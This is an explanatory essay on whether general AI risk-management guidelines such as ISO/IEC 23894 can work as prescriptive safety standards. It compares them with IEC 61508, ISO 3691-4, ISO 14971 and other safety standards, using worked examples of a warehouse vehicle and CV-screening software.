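# Whether general AI risk-management guidelines can function as prescriptive safety standards

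## What a technical standard is and what makes one prescriptive

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for repeated use. Standards specify, for example, the size of a sheet of paper, the shape of a plug and the strength of a ladder. Standards bodies now also publish documents on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, organising their life cycle, judging the quality of their data, and keeping them controllable and explainable. Most of these documents list what an organisation should consider and record, but let the organisation decide how safe its system must be.

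Safety standards for machinery or aircraft often go further than the AI guidelines by setting limits and tests that an outsider can apply. Whether the guidelines could do the same, as written or after redrafting, depends partly on drafting conventions that are easy to overlook. For example, the choice of a single verb can determine whether an auditor has a requirement to check.

### Who writes the standards

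Two organisations in Geneva dominate international standard-setting. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most fields, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, which send experts to technical committees and vote on drafts. ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017 and its secretariat is ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that the subcommittee first met in April 2018. SC 42 has formal links with the committees for machinery safety and medical equipment, and each side can read the other's documents.

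In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21 (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Its main task is to write standards that support the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes the process. National bodies appoint experts, whom CEN and CENELEC do not pay. The experts draft by consensus, the national bodies comment and vote, and the committee reuses ISO and IEC texts where it can. Companies may ignore the finished standards and interpret the law for themselves. But once the Commission cites a standard that it requested (a harmonised standard), authorities presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

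The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that issues guidance under its own name. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, group it with the ISO and IEC documents on risk management. In their reading, all of these documents call on organisations to set criteria for acceptable risk without giving meaningful guidance on how to do so.

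### Document types and the verbs that matter

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021) sets out what each type may contain. An International Standard is the full product of the consensus process. A Technical Specification is for subjects on which the members cannot yet agree, or where the technology is still developing. It may contain requirements, and ISO and IEC chose this type for TS 22440, their document on AI inside safety-related functions. A Technical Report contains only information, such as survey results or an account of the state of the art, and may not include requirements or even recommendations.

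The label "International Standard" is therefore a poor guide to how demanding a document is. The Directives define a standard to include "rules, guidelines or characteristics", so a text made up of advice qualifies. For example, ISO/IEC 23894, the international document on AI risk management, is labelled an "International Standard" on its cover, although its title describes it as "Guidance".

The verbs in a standard show which of its statements are requirements. ISO's advice for drafters uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permission. The Directives also give two other words stricter meanings than they have in ordinary English.

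| Verb | What it marks | Can an auditor record a failure against the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| shall | a requirement | yes |
| should | a recommendation | no |
| may | a permission | no |
| can | a possibility or capability | no |
| must | a constraint from outside the document, such as a law | no |

Standards writers do not always choose their verbs carefully. KAN (2015), the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, warned that a poorly chosen verb creates unintended room for interpretation.

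Standards also distinguish between normative and informative text. Normative text states a document's scope or sets out its provisions, while informative text helps the reader understand or use the document. A normative clause can consist entirely of recommendations, worded with "should", because recommendations count as provisions, so "normative" does not mean "mandatory". Informative text has even less force than a recommendation. In ISO/IEC 23894, the annexes that list common AI objectives and sources of risk are all informative, although an engineer might find them the most concrete part of the document.

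Only requirements can be audited. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Guidance for drafting normative documents* (2025) defines conformity assessment, which includes auditing, testing and certification, as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. A recommendation (a "should") gives an auditor nothing to demonstrate, because a company that does something else still conforms, even if it never considered the recommendation.

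### Design, performance and process rules

Drafters can aim a rule at the make-up of a product, at its behaviour, or at the work of the people who produce it.

Design rules specify a product's parts and materials. The Directives give the example of a table that "shall have four wooden legs". Anyone can quickly check whether a table complies, but the rule excludes a sound table with three steel legs.

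Performance rules specify how a product must behave and leave its design open. For example, a table must stay upright and in one piece under stated loads, whatever its legs are made of. Pouget and colleagues give the example of food law, under which a food is acceptable if a laboratory test on a representative sample finds less than a set concentration of lead. ISO/IEC tell drafters to write performance rules whenever possible because these leave the most room for new technical solutions, but they concede that testing can become complicated, costly and slow.

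Process rules specify the steps that someone must follow. For example, a restaurant might have to measure the temperature of its fridge twice a day and keep a log. An inspector can easily check the log, but if the rule requires nothing more, the restaurant can comply even when its fridge is too warm.

Under the Directives, drafters should normally leave out the manufacturing process and specify tests on the final product, except in fields such as pressure vessels, where manufacture has to be inspected. Pouget and Zuhdi explain why AI standards have reversed this priority. Engineers can break conventional software into components, check each one against its specification and then validate the combination. A machine-learned model has no such hand-designed parts, so developers have to rely on testing, and test results are a poor guide to how the model will behave in new situations. Many AI standards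 therefore concentrate on governance, transparency and human control, and stay vague on technical specifications. The pressure-vessel exception suggests that process rules have a legitimate place in serious safety work, but a boiler also has to pass a pressure test.

A standard is prescriptive, as the word is used here, if it fixes the design, the method or the threshold, so that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict. Writers on regulation often reserve the word for design rules, but this wider sense is more useful for AI. The lead limit and a detailed test procedure are both prescriptive in this sense. A process standard, by contrast, fixes the steps an organisation takes and leaves the result to the organisation.

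### What makes a requirement checkable

Two systems will serve as examples. The first is a driverless vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. It must stop when a machine-learned model detects a person in its camera images. This is a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, and industry has long had a general standard for it, IEC 61508. The second system ranks job applicants by their CVs. It can turn people away because of their sex or ethnic origin, a harm that is not physical and that they may never discover.

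A checkable requirement, for either system, has four elements:

- an obligation;
- a defined property or measure;
- an acceptance criterion;
- a method of verification.

This list is meant for comparing AI guidelines with safety standards. Neither ISO nor any other body has issued it, but its elements are conventional. The Directives define a requirement as an expression of "objectively verifiable criteria" from which no deviation is permitted, and they forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Splitting the idea into four parts shows which part a given sentence lacks.

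A requirement for the warehouse vehicle might read: "At full load and top rated speed, the vehicle shall stop at least 0.5 metres short of an adult-sized dummy standing in its path, in 60 out of 60 trials, under the lighting conditions in Annex A." The word "shall" creates the obligation. The property is the distance between vehicle and dummy, the criterion is at least half a metre in every trial, and the method is a track test under the listed conditions. Two competent testers would reach the same verdict, except that chance could change the result for a borderline vehicle.

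Replacing the verbs in guidance does not turn it into a safety requirement. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) includes the sentence "Risk management should take into account the whole system". This is sensible advice, and is intended only as advice, but it contains no obligation, measure, criterion or method. Changing "should" to "shall" would supply only the obligation. One assessor might still accept a paragraph in a risk register, while another might ask for a full analysis of the vehicle, its brakes and the warehouse layout, and the text would support both.

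A requirement can also be checkable without being good. If the vehicle fails to stop with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through 60 trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^60, which is about 4.6 per cent for a vehicle that fails one time in twenty. Sixty clean runs therefore show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that the vehicle fails less than about one time in twenty. That is probably too weak an assurance for people who work near it. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, the testers would need roughly 30,000 clean runs. The Directives bar drafters from specifying a product's reliability if no known test method can verify it in a reasonably short time. This rule is a problem for standards on machine-learned detectors, because the failure rates that matter most take the longest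 to verify.

Numerical limits are still possible for some systems that err at some rate. Diagnostic tests err too, and Pouget and Zuhdi point to a European Commission specification for tests that detect conditions such as HIV or SARS-CoV-2. It fixes the number of experiments, who administers the test (laypeople or experts), the metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance, so it contains all four elements. This is possible because each test has the narrow purpose of detecting a given condition. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the AI Act standards can produce similar numbers, because the Act covers too many kinds of system and nobody has decades of experience with them. That is a strong argument against a single threshold for all AI, but a much weaker one against a threshold for warehouse vehicles that must stop for people.

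CV screening is harder, mostly because of the threshold. An auditor can measure the difference in average scores between men and women, but also needs to know how large a difference is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi imagine the Commission deciding that, for systems that perform job evaluations, a consistent 20 per cent disparity between protected groups would require further investigation, with a much lower figure for access to medical services. These figures are only illustrations, and the 20 per cent threshold would trigger an inquiry without settling whether the system passes. They also report that CEN and CENELEC hesitate to set such thresholds because the drafters feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law on fundamental rights. People broadly agree that a vehicle should not hit anyone, but they agree far less on what counts as a fair ranking, and a better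 test procedure will not resolve that disagreement.

The same test is formal in Europe, where a harmonised standard must contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods" to pass its assessment, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*. The guidance also bars texts that let users decide on the specification for themselves, as general risk-management guidelines more or less do. For AI, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for verification methods and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable", and accepts specifications based on technology, process or methodology. Process rules can therefore meet the European requirement if an outsider can verify them. For example, an outsider can verify that a company has written down its criteria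 for acceptable risk, but this does not show that the criteria are good.

Drafters in established fields also struggle to write tests that are reproducible and can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. CEN's *The Annex Z* (2024) reports that 28 per cent of assessments found a failure on this criterion.

### Three senses of "function as"

Whether AI guidelines can function as safety standards depends on whether they contain checkable requirements, whether law or contracts give them force, and whether following them makes systems safer.

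Whether a standard can be checked, whether it binds anyone, and whether following it makes a product safe are separate questions. The ISO/IEC Directives state that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. The obligation comes from legislation or from a contract that refers to the standard. The stopping test for the warehouse vehicle would be fully checkable but would bind nobody until, say, a warehouse owner wrote it into a purchase contract. The owner could also write ISO/IEC 23894 into the contract, and the supplier would then have to comply with a text that contains little for a court or an auditor to check. A careless manufacturer's vehicle might pass all 60 trials even though its camera misses people who crouch behind pallets, because the test dummy was standing up. A careful manufacturer might find and fix the same fault while following purely advisory guidance.

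## How safety standards work in other industries

Safety standards in established industries vary in how prescriptive they are. The standard for driverless trucks specifies how reliable their detection of people must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets a failure rate for each of four safety levels but lets its users choose the level. The main risk-management standard for medical devices sets no limit on risk. Regulators and engineers rely on all three, largely because a law, a regulator or a more specific standard supplies the requirements that each one leaves open.

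### From hazard to safety integrity level

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. It is intended first to help committees write standards for particular products and industries, and second for developers to use directly where no such standard exists. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

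The safety work starts with a hazard analysis. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) places it third among the 16 stages of a life cycle that runs from concept to disposal. Engineers list the ways the system can cause harm and estimate the risk of each, which combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The warehouse vehicle, for example, might run into someone, drop its load on them or trap them against a rack.

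The engineers then compare each risk with the tolerable risk. If the risk is higher, the difference is the necessary risk reduction. An electronic safety function can provide part of it, and a barrier or a lower speed limit can provide the rest. The risk that remains after these measures, called the residual risk, must not exceed the tolerable risk.

IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk in terms of "the current values of society". Ladkin objects that this leaves unclear who accepts the risk and how anyone would find out what society's values are. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, and people still drove, so by this definition German roads were safe. This matters because every later calculation in the standard depends on a figure for tolerable risk, which the standard does not provide.

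Once someone has supplied that number, the arithmetic can be simple. Take a valve that shuts when a tank is about to overfill. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula for the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) that such a function may have:

PFDavg = *h* / *d*

Here *d* is how often something calls on the valve, and *h* is the highest tolerable rate of the hazardous event. Suppose that the tank would overfill once in ten years without the valve, and that one overflow in 5,000 years is tolerable. The valve may then fail on 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, or one in 500. This puts it in the second of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which set how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the bounds:

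| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that "low demand" means no more than one demand a year. The warehouse vehicle may meet people many times an hour, so the hourly figures apply to it. At SIL 2, its stopping function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of non-stop running.

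The table does not show which level a given function needs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the new Part 1, states in a note that it does not specify the level for any safety function or mandate a way of determining that level. IEC's Part 5 (2010) gives several quantitative and qualitative methods, but only as examples. Two competent teams could therefore assign different levels to the same stopping function and both conform.

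How far they are likely to differ depends on the data. Rail operators know how often drivers collapse at the controls. Ladkin points out that once a rail authority has set a tolerable risk, engineers can use that rate to determine the safety integrity level (SIL) for the dead man's handle, the lever that brakes the train when the driver lets go. Air traffic control has no such baseline because busy airspace has always had controllers, so nobody knows how many collisions there would be without them.

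### Numbers for hardware, methods for software

IEC 61508 treats hardware and software differently because they fail differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes hardware failures as random events whose rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, which means they have a definite cause in the design, such as two threads that access a shared variable at the wrong moment, and recur until someone changes the design.

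For hardware, engineers calculate the probability of failure and compare it with the target. A common approximation for a single low-demand channel is PFDavg ≈ λ*T*/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and *T* is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure happens, on average, halfway between tests. If the overfill valve has one such failure per million hours and a technician tests it once a year, the result is about 0.0044, within the SIL 2 band.

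Adding a second valve, so that either can stop the flow, reduces the chance of failure by an amount that depends on whether the valves fail independently. If they do, the approximation becomes (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is in the SIL 4 band. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, such as dirt or a careless technician, the result rises to about 0.00046, which is only SIL 3. The 61508 Association's training workshop *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) covers both common causes and imperfect tests for this reason. An outsider can check the calculation, though the share of common-cause failures is often an informed guess.

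Redundancy also makes it easier to prove very low failure rates by testing. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the approach behind a BMW automated driving system, gives the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If their misses are independent, the combined system has an estimated failure probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed if something like fog blinds all the sensors at once.

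According to the IEC, the probability of systematic failures, including software failures, cannot in general be quantified, but developers who meet all the requirements may claim that the safety function has achieved its target. This claim is a convention, since nobody has shown by measurement that software written to the rules for safety integrity level (SIL) 3 fails less than once in ten million hours.

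These requirements cover how developers specify, design, write and test the software. IEC's draft of the software part (2025) has a normative annex on selecting techniques and measures. For each SIL, the tables in this part mark a technique as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or make no recommendation for or against it. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation on using formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving properties of it) to specify SIL 1 software, but highly recommends them at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission to the assessor.

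These tables are process rules, but they are much more specific than advice to manage risk well. An assessor can check whether the developers used a listed technique, and the SIL determines how demanding the list is. The new draft of Part 1 adds minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the work.

Following the tables may not achieve the reliability that the SILs require. Ladkin notes that no one has shown an association between a particular technique and a particular failure rate, and reports that many thoughtful engineers consider the SIL requirements irrecoverably flawed. Ladkin would let developers use any technique but require them to demonstrate the result. However, statistical testing cannot feasibly confirm failure rates below about one in 100,000 hours, as two pairs of researchers argued in 1993. Werling and colleagues still find no broadly accepted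 way to validate software reliability statistically, but say the prescribed methods have been validated in practice on past projects. The tables therefore look defensible as codified experience, but the failure rates next to them are targets and give little indication of how often the software will fail.

Machine learning fits this scheme badly, partly because a learned function often has no specification written in advance to check it against. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) lists this problem among others.

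### Cars, aircraft and diagnostic tests

The car industry has its own version of IEC 61508, ISO 26262, which leaves engineers less freedom in choosing the safety integrity level. They rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or others can still avoid harm). They then use a table to find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces a version of the table in which half of the 36 combinations need no ASIL and only the worst needs ASIL D. Loss of both rear lights is rated ASIL A, while an airbag inflating without a crash is rated ASIL D.

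The table removes one source of disagreement, but engineers can still argue over the ratings that go into it. Engineers may also have to change the ratings for a car that drives itself. A fault that an attentive driver could easily correct becomes hard to control if nobody is watching the road, so the same component may need a higher ASIL.

ISO 26262 takes the intended behaviour of the car as given. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the specification does not require an automated car to slow down for potholes. Driving into one at full speed is then not a malfunction, so the standard leads to no safety requirement. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers intended behaviour and the limits of sensors, but they find it vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole car into a performance target for each component.

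Aircraft makers use DO-178C for software. The standard has five levels based on the effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). Software must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level A, someone independent of the developer must confirm 30 of the 71. Lohn associates level A with a rate of one failure per billion hours, but also quotes DO-178C's statement that the likelihood of software errors cannot be quantified like that of random hardware failures. The rate is a target for the aircraft function, and the software contributes by meeting its objectives.

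Some of these objectives are precise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can independently change that decision's outcome. Coverage is measurable and has a threshold, so two assessors with the same program and test records should agree on whether the developers have achieved it. But coverage measures how thoroughly the developers tested the code, and a program that correctly implements a dangerous specification can still pass.

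The European Commission's common specifications for diagnostic tests set thresholds for the product itself. The 2009 version required the maker of an HIV antibody screening test to try it on at least 400 specimens positive for HIV-1 and 100 positive for HIV-2. The maker also had to test samples from 5,000 blood donors, and at least 99.5 per cent of the uninfected ones had to test negative. The maker cannot choose a lower threshold. It helps that the test has a narrow purpose, that other methods can establish whether a specimen is really positive, and that the Commission has the authority to set the threshold.

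### How machinery standards build on one another

Machinery safety standards fall into three types, A, B and C. ISO 12100, the type A standard, gives general principles for all machines. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines. ISO 13849, for example, covers safety functions in control systems. Type C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO 3691-4, for example, covers driverless industrial trucks, including those used in warehouses. Where a type C standard differs from a type A or B standard, the type C standard takes precedence.

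ISO 12100 requires the warehouse vehicle's manufacturer to assess the hazards and then reduce the risks in a fixed order, which Pouget and Zuhdi also find in other safety sectors. The manufacturer first designs hazards out, for example by rounding the vehicle's edges and limiting its speed, then adds protective measures such as person detection, and finally uses warnings and instructions for the remaining risks. Going straight to warnings would break the standard. But ISO 12100 on its own would not specify how safe the vehicle must be, so the manufacturer would still have to judge when it had reduced the risks enough.

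ISO 13849 adds a scale for the safety functions, from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. PL d allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours, the same range as SIL 2. The standard includes a method for choosing the level based on the severity of the injury, people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding harm.

For driverless trucks, the committee behind ISO 3691-4 has already chosen the minimum performance levels (PLs). TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reports that the 2020 edition lists 27 safety functions, each with its own minimum. Detecting people and controlling the brakes both require PL d, while the parking brake needs only PL b. A new edition followed in June 2023, and Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) reports that the standard sets performance levels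 for functions such as detecting people. The final draft, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), also lists a separate clause in its contents on tests for detecting people.

ISO 3691-4 also imposes a stronger obligation than the older European standard, EN 1525. Under EN 1525, the detection device had to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland points out that an assessor now has to examine the whole system, including the brakes.

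Other rules depend on where the truck operates. The truck may travel at its rated speed if it has more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and its detection system is active. If detection is muted in the same space, the limit is 0.3 metres per second, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings.

The manufacturer of the warehouse vehicle therefore has to meet a set level, PL d under the 2020 edition, rather than derive one. A fleet of 50 vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 200,000 hours annually. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, the detection function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about once every five years. Most of these failures would probably injure nobody, since a person would also have to be in the vehicle's way.

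PL d covers failures of the control system, however, and a camera model can fail to detect a person while every component works as designed. A certificate for the hardware would not show how often this happens. If the model missed one person in 10,000 and the vehicle met 20 people an hour, it would miss someone every 500 hours on average, which is 2,000 times as often as PL d permits dangerous failures.

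ISO 3691-4 also has gaps. According to TÜV Rheinland, it doesn't cover people who step sideways into the truck's path, and the 2020 edition sets no performance level for steering. The manufacturer must address such hazards through its own risk assessment, so even a standard for a single type of product relies partly on the general principles.

### Medical devices: a respected standard without a risk limit

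ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, is strong evidence that a serious safety standard need not contain thresholds. Regulators around the world accept it and auditors assess companies against it, yet according to its scope section, it does not specify acceptable risk levels. The manufacturer sets the risk acceptability criterion, which determines how much risk may remain.

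The standard nevertheless sets many requirements. The manufacturer must identify the hazards of each device, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, check that the controls work, and judge the overall residual risk. It must keep collecting information after the device goes on sale. Top management must define a policy for setting the acceptability criteria, and a risk-management file must let a reader trace each hazard through analysis, evaluation and control. An auditor can fail a manufacturer for skipping a step, leaving a control unverified, or writing the criteria only after seeing the results.

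The auditor can object to less if the criteria are lax. Many manufacturers use a matrix of severity against likelihood, like the one Pouget and Zuhdi reproduce. Suppose two companies make similar infusion pumps and both rate an overdose as "significant" but "unlikely". The risk might be acceptable under one company's matrix but need further reduction under the other's, and both companies could still comply fully with ISO 14971.

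In practice, other rules narrow this freedom. EU law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. An independent body also checks the evidence before sale for most devices above the lowest risk class. Pouget and Zuhdi write that manufacturers must show that their risk controls reflect the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. Manufacturers can use regulators' criteria and clinical literature to weigh those benefits and risks.

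Product standards supply many of the missing numerical limits. For parts that connect directly to the heart, IEC 60601-1, which covers electrical medical equipment, limits the current that may leak through a patient to 10 microamperes in normal use. If a device meets such a limit, the manufacturer can presume that the residual risk from that hazard is acceptable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. The manufacturer then has little left to decide about leakage current, but must still judge the risk from hazards that no product standard covers.

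ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, is probably the established safety standard most similar to the AI risk-management guidelines. Its success shows that a general standard can be useful without setting a threshold for acceptable risk. But manufacturers who apply it can draw on decades of clinical evidence, product standards and regulatory review. A developer of CV-screening software who followed the same procedure would find no equivalent of the limits on leakage current that product standards set for medical devices.

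### Why some industries moved away from prescription

Not every industry has moved towards more detailed rules. On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, killing 167 people. A day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. The platform had a permit system to prevent such mistakes, but workers often did not follow it properly.

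Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He criticised the existing regulations for imposing solutions instead of setting objectives. Such rules fell behind the technology, could discourage sound innovations, and risked making compliance more important than safety. He recommended that each operator submit a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. Regulations requiring safety cases followed in 1992, and the Health and Safety Executive replaced the previous regulator.

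An oil company knows its own platform better than the author of a general rulebook can. A safety case requires the company to analyse that platform, including hazards that no rule mentions, and puts the burden of proof on the party that creates the risk. Safety cases also suit English law, which requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Ladkin traces this test to a 1949 judgment, under which employers must weigh a risk against the time, trouble and money needed to avert it. They may stop reducing the risk only when these are greatly out of proportion to it, and a fixed list of equipment cannot account for that comparison at every site.

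Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescription than this history might suggest. People failed to follow the permit procedure, and Cullen also found that government inspections had been superficial, so better enforcement of the old rules might have helped. The reforms also still used numerical criteria. Operators had to provide a temporary refuge from fire and smoke, and the regulator's benchmark was that accidents should not make it unusable more than about once in 1,000 years.

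Safety cases have also failed. In 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors, missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the format makes this mistake more likely, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

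An inspector of ordinary competence can enforce prescriptive rules, but a safety case needs a reviewer who understands the technology well enough to notice what is missing and has the power to refuse permission. It is hard to establish whether safety cases have reduced accidents, because the British offshore industry's regulator, equipment and working practices changed in the same years.

Engineers and regulators often combine the two approaches. The draft of the new IEC 61508 suggests a safety case as one way to show that a system meets the standard's requirements. Ladkin reports that the Health and Safety Executive often used IEC 61508 as a reference when judging whether a company had reduced risk far enough. A company may choose other methods, but it then has to persuade the regulator that they are good enough.

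## How the general AI risk-management guidelines work

Under ISO/IEC 23894, the international guideline on AI risk, an organisation studies its circumstances, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each risk is, and decides which risks it can accept. It then treats the others, watches for changes and starts again. IEC 61508 and ISO 14971 set out much the same steps but require them of anyone who claims conformity, while ISO/IEC 23894 only recommends them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but they apply to how an organisation manages AI and set no level of safety for its products.

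### What ISO/IEC 23894 takes from ISO 31000

ISO/IEC 23894 extends ISO 31000, a 16-page guideline on managing any kind of risk in any industry. A bank might use ISO 31000 to manage the risk of bad loans, and a hospital might use it to manage the risk of power cuts. ISO 31000 consists of principles, a framework for building risk management into an organisation, and a process that runs as a loop. ISO/IEC 23894 has the same parts in the same order. Some of its clauses, such as the one on integrating risk management into the organisation, only refer the reader to ISO 31000, while others add advice on AI.

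Both documents define risk differently from safety engineering. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a product that might sell better than expected carries risk. In safety standards, risk concerns only harm, and ISO/IEC warn in a note that the difference often causes confusion. A safety engineer assessing the warehouse vehicle starts from the person it might hit, while a manager using ISO 31000 starts from the firm's objectives, which probably include avoiding injuries but also fast deliveries and low costs. The guideline does not specify how much weight to give injuries.

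ISO 31000 has eight principles. ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing to three of them, under which risk management should be integrated, structured and customised to the organisation. It adds advice on AI to the other five, and this advice could help the makers of the CV-screening software. Following it, they would talk to the people the software affects, who may know where the training data are misleading, where a human should review decisions and what would count as fair. They would examine how the software interacts with existing social patterns, including those in employment. They would also take into account that past data on AI are scarce, that some systems go on learning after release, and that researchers may discover new risks.

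ISO/IEC 23894 lists ISO 31000 as a normative reference, a label for documents whose content forms part of a standard's requirements. However, ISO 31000 consists of guidelines, so the reference adds no requirements that an auditor could enforce. CEN approved ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard without modification in February 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024). Standards bodies in 34 countries then had until August 2024 to adopt it as a national standard, but companies there may still ignore it.

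### Once round the loop

ISO and IEC sell the full text of ISO/IEC 23894. The free preview ends before the clause on the risk-management loop, so that clause's exact wording is not freely available, but its headings match those in ISO 31000.

The organisation begins by considering its context, which ISO/IEC say includes AI laws, ethical guidelines, technical trends, public expectations and contracts. They single out the effect of continuous learning on contractual guarantees. For example, if the warehouse vehicle's model keeps learning after delivery, the supplier may no longer be able to guarantee that the vehicle detects people as reliably as it did in the acceptance test.

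At this stage the organisation also defines its risk criteria, including the risk acceptability criterion. Both documents leave these criteria to the organisation's own leaders. ISO expects top management to help establish the "amount and type of risk" that the organisation may take. ISO/IEC describe a governing body that defines the overall appetite for risk and delegates decisions about particular risks to management.

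The next step, identification, takes up about three pages, more than any other step. The organisation works from its objectives and from common sources of risk. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* names some of the objectives, including accountability, expertise in AI, fairness, and the availability and quality of training and test data. The sources of risk include complex environments, high levels of automation and problems specific to machine learning. Using these lists, the warehouse vehicle's team might notice that its training images show hardly anyone crouching or carrying a large box.

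In the analysis, the team estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk. ISO's definition of likelihood covers objective and subjective estimates, in numbers or in words. A team could therefore run 30,000 trials and report a miss rate, or ask three engineers how likely a miss is and record "unlikely".

The team then evaluates each risk by comparing the estimate with the criteria the organisation set at the start. This comparison determines whether the vehicle is safe enough to use, yet the clause on it is less than a page long.

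If a risk is too high, the organisation treats it. The options in ISO 31000 include giving up the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the event less likely or less harmful, sharing the risk through insurance, and knowingly retaining it. An organisation may also increase a risk to pursue an opportunity. ISO 31000 does not rank these options, whereas ISO 12100 sets a fixed order for reducing risks. A supplier who insured against injury claims and left a poor camera in place would violate ISO 12100 but could cite insurance as an option under ISO 31000.

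Monitoring feeds information from use back into the risk process. It matters more for AI than for most machines, because a model can change through learning and customers may use it in ways its developer did not expect. Without monitoring, a supplier might never learn that a customer has moved its vehicles to a much darker warehouse. ISO/IEC advise developers to track such uses. They acknowledge that contracts and intellectual property can limit this, and recommend recording these restrictions as part of the risk process.

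### Two firms with the same vehicle

Suppose that Firm A and Firm B each run 100 identical warehouse vehicles. The detector misses one person in 10,000 encounters, and each vehicle has 200 encounters a day. One miss in 100 ends in contact, because most people step aside or are not quite in the vehicle's path. The expected number of contacts per vehicle per day is:

200 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 0.0002

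That is one contact in 5,000 days, or about 13.7 years if the vehicle runs every day. For the fleet of 100, it is one contact every 50 days, or 7.3 a year.

Firm A accepts the risk because its criterion allows one contact per vehicle in ten years, while Firm B rejects it because its criterion allows only one contact a year across the whole fleet. To meet its criterion with the same number of vehicles, Firm B would need a detector that misses at most one person in 73,000, or another measure that reduces contacts by as much.

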